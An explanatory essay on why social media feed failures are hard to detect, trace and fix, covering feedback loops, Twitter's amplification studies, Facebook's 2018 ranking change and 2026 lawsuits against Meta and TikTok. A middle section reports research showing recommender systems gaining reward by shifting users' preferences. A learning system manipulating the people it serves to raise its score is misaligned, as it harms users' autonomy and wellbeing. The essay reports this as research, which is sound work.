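The dispute over the 2020 study would have been much easier to resolve if Meta had published a dated list of its ranking changes. Guess and colleagues registered their plans before the experiment, but platforms don't register changes to their software. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is under study could improve its ranking while the study runs, though they don't claim that Meta did so.

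Outsiders have lost some of the data they used to get for free. In their 2024 letter, Bagchi and colleagues wrote that X and Reddit had become less transparent over the previous two years, and that Meta had not updated the dataset behind their analysis since 2022. Jackson adds that Meta made its platforms harder for academics to study and set up no research partnership for the 2024 election. Even the old interfaces, which were good for counting public posts, couldn't show which posts a ranking had put in front of which users.

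Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main attempt to give researchers a right to platform data, so that access doesn't depend on the platforms' permission. The DSA is the EU law that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. Under Article 40, researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base. For many of the big American companies, that country is Ireland.

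An applicant for internal data has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections, public health or children, or the measures a platform takes against them. A journalist working on a news story doesn't qualify, and neither does a researcher studying only American voters. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. A platform could readily object that its ranking model is a trade secret.

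Access to internal data opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, and none of the studies described here used it. Access to public data began earlier, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who were entitled to that data.

For a ranking dispute like the one over 2020, the most useful request would be for a log of ranking changes and the results of the company's own A/B tests. Researchers could then compare the weeks before and after each change, and see whether the company had found evidence of harm that it didn't publish. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them change anyone's feed, so they still need a browser extension or the company's cooperation to test a ranking that the company has never tested.

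## Tracing a failure to its cause when the feed and its users shape each other

Suppose a regulator obtains a company's logs and finds that the company's feed shows twice as much angry political content as it did two years ago. To fix this, the company has to know why it happened. Engineers may have raised the weight on replies, users may have developed a taste for arguments, or authors may have discovered that angry posts do well. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and they are hard to tell apart because in a feedback loop each of these changes encourages the others.

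### Where a loop can form

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted feedback loops by what a decision changes. Applied to a feed, their five types look like this:

| Loop | What the recommendation changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the service | People bored by football leave |
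| Individual | What a user wants | Someone who sees a lot of football starts to enjoy it |
| Feature | What the system records about a user | A click history fills with football because the feed offered little else |
| Model | Which examples the model learns from | Nobody saw the gardening video, so the model has no data on it |
| Outcome | What the user does this time | A football video at the top gets clicks that it wouldn't have got lower down |

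The table has no separate row for creators. The closest match is what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. If a college publishes its admission rules, some applicants will learn more and others will only practise for the test. Similarly, a creator who learns that a feed rewards replies could make a more useful bicycle-repair video, or could add a provocative question to the end of the old one. Replies may rise equally in both cases.

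Pagan and colleagues then simulated the loops one at a time, with 1,000 users and a single video. The software recommended the video to anyone whose predicted interest was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first two simulations, one group's average interest was 0.7 and the other's was 0.3.

In the sampling simulation, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the individual simulation, recommendations shifted people's interests, and the two groups drifted to opposite extremes. Engineers watching clicks per recommendation would see an improvement in both simulations, although nobody's interests changed in the sampling one. They could distinguish the two by following the same users over time.

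A feedback loop can also correct an error. In the feature simulation, the two groups were equally interested, but the software initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2. New clicks gradually eliminated the error. So finding a feedback loop in a failing feed doesn't prove that the loop caused the failure.

### A model that changes what it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical account of these loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a feed puts a video that is predicted to get clicks near the top, where more people click on it.

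Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the engineers choose. In performative prediction, each model produces its own data, so a good model can mean two things:

- A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that the stable model itself produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that it produces itself.

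Both definitions concern prediction error only, so an optimal model may be bad for users.

Suppose a video's true click rate depends on the predicted rate as follows:

true click rate = 0.3 + 0.4 × predicted click rate

When the predicted click rate is zero, the ranking does not boost the video, and 30% of viewers click. Engineers start with a prediction of 0.3, observe the clicks, and retrain the model on them.

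| Round | Predicted rate | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.468 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.487 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.008 |
| Eventually | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The prediction settles at 0.5 because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. An alert that compares predictions with clicks might go off in the first round, but it would then stop. By that time the loop has raised the click rate from 0.3 to 0.5. On a dashboard, it looks as though the video was always this popular and the model's predictions gradually became more accurate.

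In this example 0.5 is also the optimal prediction, but if the base rate is 0.2 instead of 0.3, retraining no longer settles on the optimal prediction. It settles at one third, where the average squared error is 0.222 (counting a click as 1 and no click as 0). Predicting zero would lower the click rate to 0.2 and the average squared error to 0.2. That prediction is wrong, since a fifth of viewers still click, but the error is lower because viewers act more alike and are easier to predict. With a base rate of 0.4, the optimal prediction is 1, which raises the click rate to 0.8. Retraining doesn't find these extremes, but a system that minimized error while accounting for its own influence would.

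Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to optimal. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In the example, each round multiplies the error by 0.4, but the error would grow if that factor were greater than 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error.

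The proofs also assume that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when the company uses it. That is reasonable if a video gets extra clicks only because of its position, since the extra clicks disappear when the video moves down. But if people have become football fans while using the new model, the assumption is less reasonable, because going back to the old model wouldn't bring back their old tastes. Either explanation could produce exactly the numbers in the table.

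A company can measure the short-term part of such a loop with an experiment. It could rank the video for some random viewers as if the predicted rate were 0.2, and for others as if it were 0.6. The true rates would be 0.38 and 0.54. Dividing the difference of 0.16 by the 0.4 gap between the predictions gives the loop's strength, 0.4, and subtracting the loop's effect from either rate gives the base rate of 0.3. An engineer who suspects the loop can therefore find it, even though monitoring prediction error alone would not reveal it. A short experiment would still miss slow changes in taste. It would also miss most of the effect of creators' responses, because those affect every viewer's feed.

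### What simulations add

Researchers cannot rerun a real platform's history or know for certain what its users would have liked, so they simulate users whose tastes they set themselves. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users under several recommendation methods. It compares the users' choices with those they would have made if the software had known their true preferences.

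When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When they retrained it repeatedly on the choices it had influenced, every method except random recommendation made choices more alike than was ideal, without a corresponding gain for users. The choices of users who benefited less from the recommendations had generally also become more like those of their nearest neighbour. None of this reflected a change in taste, because the researchers had fixed everyone's preferences, but an analyst with only the logs could easily have concluded that it did.

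The simulation also held constant what producers supply. Chaney and colleagues note that companies such as Amazon and Netflix already use viewing data to decide what to produce, so recommendations may eventually change which items exist. That would make it even harder to infer people's preferences from their choices.

Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, tested whether the same items would become popular when a simulation was repeated. They simulated 4,000 users and 200 items, and started each run from a different small sample of data. When the software always recommended the item it predicted a user was most likely to choose, an item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. Recommending a random item some of the time made popularity more consistent between runs. It also improved the software's predictions and led users to choose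 more items.

If real feeds behave this way, a few early clicks may be the only difference between a conspiracy video that became very popular and a hundred forgotten videos. The ranking rule would then explain why some video was likely to take off, but not why that one did. Occasional random recommendations would give investigators better evidence about causes, though Burghardt and Lerman warn that such recommendations could also expose people to low-quality or harmful items.

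The terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" can obscure a difference in causes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses "filter bubble" for software that selects a narrow range of content, and "echo chamber" for a user's interest growing or shrinking through repeated exposure. It derives conditions under which interest moves to an extreme and illustrates them with synthetic data. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this model treats users and items as independent, whereas many recommender systems predict what one person will like from what similar people liked.

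This objection applies to simulations in general, because they contain only the loops their designers put in. Chaney and colleagues show that retraining alone can make people's choices more alike, but this doesn't establish that it has done so on YouTube. Burghardt and Lerman explain that real logs can't easily settle the matter because they don't record whether someone would have chosen an item the software never recommended.

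### Systems that gain by changing their users

In these simulations, people's behaviour changes as a side effect. A learning system could also change people because doing so improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes its own inputs, for instance by altering what its users like or driving some of them away.

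Suppose a recommender shows a user one video a day, and the user clicks on gardening videos 35% of the time and football videos 30% of the time. Each day of football raises the football rate by two percentage points, up to a maximum of 60%. A system that maximises the chance of the next click shows gardening every day and gets an average of 10.5 clicks in 30 days. A system that maximises clicks over the whole month shows football every day and gets an average of 15.6. The second system therefore has an incentive to change the user's interests, even though nobody told it to do so and both systems count clicks the same way.

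Krueger and colleagues found that the learning method can also affect whether a recommender changes its users. They added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a system learns, to a toy model of content recommendation. Strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the users they served. The researchers also built small tests for this behaviour. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a common method for learning from rewards, both sometimes failed the tests but passed once the researchers applied a remedy.

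This makes it harder to trace a failure by reading a ranking formula. Engineers could leave every weight in the formula unchanged, adopt a more powerful learning method, and inadvertently give the system a new way to raise its score. However, the experiment shows only that this can happen in a toy environment, not that any company's feed has learned to do it.

The evidence from live feeds supports a weaker claim, that a feed can change the data it learns from. In the 2023 field experiment on X, people kept following the activist accounts that the ranked feed had led them to after the ranking was off. Because X takes many of its candidate posts from followed accounts, those follows would have affected which posts the ranking could choose from later. The experiment is good evidence for the weaker claim, but it doesn't show that the software gained anything from the change or that the users'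 political views had changed.

### Why Twitter's ranking amplified the right

Twitter is the best-documented case of a company that found a pattern in its feed and then struggled to explain it. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed. This holdout contained about 11.6 million accounts, according to The Conversation, and nearly 2 million of them were active daily. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared the holdout with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

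The researchers, most of whom worked at Twitter, studied tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They measured a party's amplification by how much more likely users were to see its tweets on the ranked feed:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

Amplification of 0% means both groups were equally likely to see a tweet from the party, and 100% means ranked-feed users were twice as likely. In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

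Huszár and colleagues could rule out some simple explanations. The gap remained when they excluded senior members of government, and the ranking did not consistently favour either governments or oppositions. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

The researchers found no statistically significant association between an individual politician's amplification and their party. Parties can still differ in total amplification because politicians in the same party can reach the same people. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and on the chronological feed each politician reaches a separate 100 users. The ranked feed doubles every politician's reach to 200. If one party's politicians both reach the same 200 people, the party's total reach hasn't changed and its amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians reach separate audiences,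 the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 100%. The individual result therefore counts somewhat against the theory that Twitter gave right-wing politicians a bonus, although amplification varied so much within parties that the test could have missed a small one.

Twitter had assigned users to the two feeds at random, so the comparison is strong evidence that the ranking caused the difference in exposure, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect. People in the holdout group saw tweets that ranked-feed users had shared, which probably made the measured effect too small. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had influenced the feed the researchers were testing.

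Twitter published the results in 2021 and said that why the pattern occurred was "a significantly more difficult question to answer", because it came from interactions between people and the platform. The company considered amplification a problem if it came from how the algorithm was built rather than how people used it. Its staff would need to analyze the pattern further before deciding what to change.

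That distinction may not be clear in a learned ranking. Suppose a right-wing tweet has a 3% chance of a reply, a left-wing tweet has a 1% chance, and a reply has a weight of 5. Replies add 0.15 to the first tweet's score and 0.05 to the second's, a gap of 0.10. The whole gap would disappear if the weight were zero, or if readers replied equally often to both tweets. Asking what share of the gap is due to the algorithm is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A company can still find out what would happen if it changed the weight, which is what it needs to know to fix the feed.

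Twitter had the logs, the code and a huge randomised experiment, and still couldn't explain the result when it published. This supports the view that failures persist because they are hard to trace, even with complete data, but it doesn't show that Twitter couldn't have found the cause. Its experiment compared ranking with no ranking, which is a poor way to identify which part of the ranking system was responsible. Changing one weight or input at a time for random groups of users would have revealed more, but the published study reports no such tests.

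Outsiders were in a worse position because Twitter didn't yet publish view counts. A tweet with 200 likes may have appealed to 2% of 10,000 viewers or to 5% of 4,000. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a study of tweets from 2007 to 2019, acknowledges that without view counts it couldn't separate people's reactions to a post from how often they saw it.

Studies of smaller groups suggest that a reader's own network shapes the political slant of their feed. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers spent five months running politically neutral automated accounts on Twitter that started by following news sources across the political spectrum. The first account a bot followed strongly influenced what it later saw and posted, and the researchers found no evidence that bias in Twitter's feed explained the differences. *Crowdsourced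 audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reports that for 51 far-left volunteers, the ranking amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8% (95% interval 5.0% to 42.6%). If a ranking mostly amplifies views that readers already hold, a nationwide political tilt in what it amplifies could come from differences between the two sides' supporters.

### A later explanation for the tilt

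In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) looked for account characteristics that might explain a similar tilt. They didn't have Twitter's 2020 data and instead reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Because most users in that sample leaned left, Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 right-leaning ones for their main analysis. They classified an account as left- or right-leaning by which users followed it.

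The tilt remained, and the presence of like-minded readers did not fully explain it. Democrats saw about twice as many right-leaning accounts in their ranked feeds as expected from the accounts they followed. Musk's own account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched users and in the ranked feeds of 179. News organisations such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times* lost the most visibility.

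Efstratiou and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each characteristic was related to an account's gain or loss when the others were held constant. Two characteristics went with gains:

- **Attention from Musk.** He had replied to or retweeted 99 of the right-leaning accounts, when about 48 would be expected if political leaning made no difference. For left-leaning accounts the numbers were 28 and 55. His attention went with an extra 1.5 of the 376 users seeing an account.
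- **Agitating content.** A language model judged whether each tweet was stirring up conflict. On average this was true of 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets, 22% of a left-leaning account's and 12% of a neutral account's.

After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, such as verification and use of links, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. Left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage, so the differences explained only part of the political gap. Altogether, the characteristics accounted for about a quarter of the variation in gains and losses.

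The study gives a plausible mechanism, but the researchers caution that their findings aren't necessarily causal. Musk may have replied to some accounts because the ranking had already put them in front of him, in which case his attention was partly a result of their visibility. The ranking may also have skewed the agitation scores, which came from tweets in the participants' feeds. If it picked out an account's angriest tweets, the account would look more agitating than it was. And if Musk favoured certain accounts because they were right-wing, adjusting for his attention would hide part of a political effect.

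Musk's attention as owner also can't explain the original finding, since he didn't own Twitter in 2020. Agitating content might explain it, but the two studies' results for officials differ. In 2020 the ranking amplified every major party that Huszár and colleagues examined, whereas government accounts in the 2023 data lost visibility. Efstratiou and colleagues suggest that the studies' different periods, countries and definitions of a government account may explain the difference.

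X could test the agitation theory on its current feed by lowering the rank of agitating posts for a random group of users and seeing whether the political gap narrows. The result would be weaker evidence about 2020, because X has since replaced both the ranking and the model behind it, and its users and authors have had years to adapt to the changes.

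## Finding who is responsible and getting them to act

Once the cause of a failure is known, someone with authority over the feed has to decide to change it. Employees, campaigners and courts that want a change need to know who can make that decision. This can be hard to establish when hundreds of people contributed to the failure and each controlled only a small part of the system.

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, holding an official responsible if their action or omission contributed to the result and they can't plead compulsion or reasonable ignorance. He preferred this to blaming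 whoever is at the top, who may have had no way of knowing what subordinates were doing, or blaming the whole organisation, which treats a clerk who objected the same as the minister who overruled her.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She counted it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and of blaming the computer, and companies claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

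Cooper, Moss, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) revisited the four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. A model's behaviour depends on the people who collected its data, wrote its software libraries, chose its objective and deployed it, and many of them never meet. Bugs are harder to recognise because people expect a model that predicts probabilities to be wrong some of the time. If X's model overestimates the chance that a reader will like a violent video, an engineer can call that ordinary statistical error. Cooper and colleagues want to settle who owes an explanation to whom, and who can question that explanation and impose consequences.

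### One harmful recommendation

Suppose that in late 2019 a Facebook user finds a post near the top of her feed that falsely says a vaccine is killing children. A stranger wrote it, a friend reshared it, and hundreds of people have left angry comments. The table shows what each party plausibly controls and knows.

| Party | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking team | The weights, and the models that predict comments and reshares | That the weights favoured posts people would discuss, but nothing about this post |
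| Integrity team, which works against misinformation and abuse | Some demotions, and proposals for changing the ranking | That posts with many angry reactions were more likely to be false |
| Executives | The company's goals, and which major proposals went ahead | Summaries of the research, and the expected cost in engagement |
| Advertisers | Where they spent their money | How their ads performed, but little about the posts nearby |
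| The author | The post | How people reacted, and perhaps that the claim was false |
| The friend and the commenters | Whether to reshare, comment or report | What the post said, but not how their reactions affected its rank |

Everyone except the advertisers contributed directly to this recommendation, and any one of several people could have prevented it by choosing differently. By Thompson's test, the friend can fairly plead ignorance. The integrity team knew about the general problem but couldn't change the weights without approval. The executives come closest to having both the knowledge and the authority, if the research reached them.

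The problem of many hands also exists among advertisers and limits their power as a group, even though they pay for nearly everything. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies boycotted Facebook over hate speech, but Facebook had about nine million advertisers, and its revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

There is an unusually detailed record of what people inside Facebook knew and did. On 11 January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would start to favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. He said research had found that connecting with people was good for well-being, while passively watching videos or reading articles might not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

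Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff hoped the change would reverse this, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Hagey and Horwitz used internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied and given to US regulators and Congress.

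The new scoring gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as the angry face or for a reshare without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before those multipliers, a pleasant holiday photo with 1,000 likes would earn 1,000 points. A provocative post with only 100 likes, 100 angry faces and 30 long comments would earn

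100 × 1 + 100 × 5 + 30 × 30 = 1,500 points.

The first signs of trouble came from outside Facebook. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the new ranking was rewarding divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to make more of it. European political parties told Facebook researchers something similar. One Polish party's social media team said the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the new ranking had unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

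An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed much of this, because a party's posts go to readers in both groups. But the complaints were weaker evidence than an experiment, since publishers and politicians had an interest in blaming Facebook for what they posted.

The researchers proposed several repairs. Merrill and Oremus (2021) followed one of them through the same documents for the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*:

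| Date | Weight of the angry reaction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait |
| 2018 | 4 likes | Facebook lowered the weight of all emoji reactions together |
| 2019 | 4 likes | Data scientists found angry reactions to be much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts, and from July staff circulated proposals to lower the weight |
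| 2020 | 1.5 likes | Facebook again lowered all the reactions together |
| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook stopped counting anger as a sign that people wanted a post |

After the last step, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Because the repair did the company no measurable harm, profit alone is a poor explanation for its delay in making it. When Facebook dropped one plan in 2019, a staff member attributed the decision to caution about giving different emotions different values.

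The objection to a second repair was clearer. Part of the score estimated how much discussion a post would set off further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that removing this part for posts on politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, proposed removing it for other subjects too. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg didn't want to go ahead if the change would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, the company's measure of success. About 16 months later, in August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

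Zuckerberg gave a different account of the company's motives in October 2021. He wrote that the 2018 change showed Facebook putting well-being ahead of profit, because the company had expected people to spend less time on the service. He added that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. A Facebook spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, and that no ranking change was their source. The long-run data on American polarisation support her on that point, but her answer doesn't address the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the ranking rewarded bad posts.

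We can use the record to separate the failure to detect from the failure to act. For the angry reaction, good evidence came about two years after the first warning, and the final repair came about 14 months after the July 2019 proposal. In the second case, the researchers had already found a workable change and tested it on part of the feed, so the delay in extending it to other subjects came from a decision. This fits the explanation that errors persist because fixing them is expensive, at least in the company's own estimate. However, Haugen chose which documents to copy, and a staff member's meeting notes may leave out good reasons for caution. The documents also can't show how much angrier the 2018 change made Facebook's users.

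### The case that responsibility is concentrated

Critics of the idea of diffuse responsibility would say that the other five rows of the table distract from the responsibility of executives. In testimony to the US Senate in October 2021, Haugen said that Zuckerberg held more than 55% of Facebook's voting shares and that nobody could hold him to account but himself. She described a company that lets metrics determine its decisions, and added that running it this way was itself a decision. On this view, executives divide up the work and set the targets, then use the division as an excuse when something goes wrong.

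The strongest evidence for this is how quickly a ranking can change when the head of the company wants it to. In February 2023 a tweet by Elon Musk about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023) that engineers started work that night and that by the next afternoon the software was multiplying the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. Facebook moved fast for a better reason days after the 2020 election, when Zuckerberg agreed to a staff proposal to give more weight to the quality of news publishers (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, New York Times, 2020).

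However, people with the authority to order a change may not know what to change. Facebook's executives had good reason to want the 2021 demotion bug fixed quickly, but it lasted for months. Musk's order was also easy to carry out because its goal was easy to measure. If he had ordered his engineers to make the feed less divisive, they would still have had to work out how to measure divisiveness and what to change to reduce it.

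Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two views:

- **Records of rejected proposals.** If the same few people keep turning down repairs that they know would work, responsibility is concentrated. If proposals die because each team thinks the decision belongs to another, it is diffuse.
- **What happens after an order.** Under concentrated responsibility, a determined executive should be able to reduce the harm and keep it down. If publishers and users adapt and the harm returns, control really is spread out.
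- **The effect of penalties.** If executives face serious costs for delay and repairs then arrive much sooner, the earlier confusion about who was responsible was probably convenient.

Facebook's record mostly supports the first view for failures the company already understood. Stepanov knew whom to ask and got an answer. The problem of many hands better explains how such failures arise and why they take so long to understand. Thompson's account allows for both, since a person can be responsible for refusing a repair without causing the whole problem.

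### How US law assigns responsibility

Penalties for failing to act depend on the law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Someone who loses her job because of a false Facebook post can therefore sue the post's author but generally not Facebook.

Courts disagree on whether Section 230 also protects a platform's decision to recommend a post. A federal appeals court ruled in Force v. Facebook (2019) that it does. The Supreme Court avoided the question in Gonzalez v. Google (2023). In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), another appeals court ruled that recommending videos to a ten-year-old was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

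Plaintiffs have responded by suing over the design of the product. The states' case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, targeted features including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, like counts and filters that alter people's looks. A law scholar explains in DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026) that the states also sued over business practices and misleading statements, so that their claims didn't depend on what users had posted.

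This approach has worked, but it steers lawsuits away from ranking. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of many of these cases, ruled that Section 230 barred individual plaintiffs' claims about using algorithms to keep minors engaged. She allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls to go ahead. Meta later cited Section 230 in an appeal to stop the states' trial. An appeals court dismissed that appeal in August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

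### The two verdicts of March 2026

Juries found against Meta on 24 and 25 March, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In the first case, New Mexico argued that Meta had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation, and the jury set a penalty of $375 million. A further award of $567 million, to repair the harm to the public, brought the total to $942 million. Meta is challenging the result. A second New Mexico case ended in October with a $25 billion penalty, but The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) says it concerned Meta's handling of data privacy.

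The second verdict, in Los Angeles, is more relevant to feeds. A young woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded her $6 million, with $4.2 million owed by Meta and $1.8 million by Google, which owns YouTube. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July.

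The Los Angeles case was a test for similar lawsuits, and California's state courts have more than 3,300 of them. The $6 million verdict matters to a company of Meta's size because Meta's share would be nearly $14 billion if every one of those lawsuits ended in the same award. They won't all end that way, because the facts differ and many cases will settle or fail. The award was for damages and didn't require Meta or YouTube to change their rankings. It also doesn't establish how much harm feeds do in general, since the jury had to decide about one person and a whole set of features.

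### The settlements with the states

The larger case began in 2023, when dozens of attorneys general sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms pushed young users into "rabbit holes" to maximise engagement and that the company knew about the harm (The Roanoke Star, *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta*, 2023). The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified that internal studies found that young users had harmful experiences much more often than Meta publicly admitted (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). If he is right, Meta had detected at least some of the harm.

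The two sides settled on 26 August and the judge approved the agreement the same day, so no jury weighed his evidence against Meta's. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas reached a separate agreement with Meta, while Florida and New Mexico stayed out. The two deals could cost the company about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

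TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, three days before a trial. The table compares the terms of that agreement with those of Meta's multistate one, as reported in Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026) and CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*.

| | Meta and 47 states | TikTok and Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
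| Payment | About $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to as much as $17.1 billion | At least $100 million, rising to as much as $300 million |
| Main condition for the higher sum | Other platforms accept comparable terms | Enough other states settle with TikTok |
| Default limits for teenagers | Two hours a day, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. | The same |
| Ranking | Teenagers may choose a chronological feed | Teenagers may choose a non-personalised feed |
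| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |

Anews' *TikTok to pay Alabama $116M to settle youth safety lawsuit* (2026) puts TikTok's basic payment at $116 million. The $183.8 million that depends on other states would bring the total to $299.8 million, just under the $300 million maximum, so the two reports may count the same money differently.

Meta also has to turn off notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and get better at detecting users under 13. It must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content, as the California Attorney General's office sets out in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This is close to what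 Cooper and colleagues recommend, because the agreement specifies who must explain themselves and to whom. But the auditor checks whether Meta keeps to the agreement, which contains little about ranking.

Neither settlement requires Meta to change the models and weights that rank posts in its feed, although the company has promised to maintain and improve its existing measures on harmful content for teenagers. In its statement *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy objects that the deal does not change a business that sells young people's attention to advertisers. Time limits do reduce how much of the feed a teenager sees, so they may prevent some harm even if the ranking stays as bad as the states alleged.

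The chronological option will matter only if people use it, and most teenagers will probably stay on the ranked feed. A trial document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). More may use the chronological feed, since a different feed may be more attractive than a reminder to stop, and the privacy group EPIC notes that parents can make it the default for their children.

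The states might not have won more by continuing to litigate. Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics object to the settlement for this reason, because they think the states obtained concessions that would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them.

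The money is unlikely to change Meta's behaviour. The guaranteed $12.2 billion is about $305 million a quarter, or 2% of the roughly $16 billion Meta earned in the quarter before the settlement, and it stays the same whether or not Meta improves its ranking. Part of the settlement money depends on rivals, which gives the states a reason to pursue YouTube and TikTok and eases Meta's fear of losing teenagers to services without limits. If the rivals agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour.

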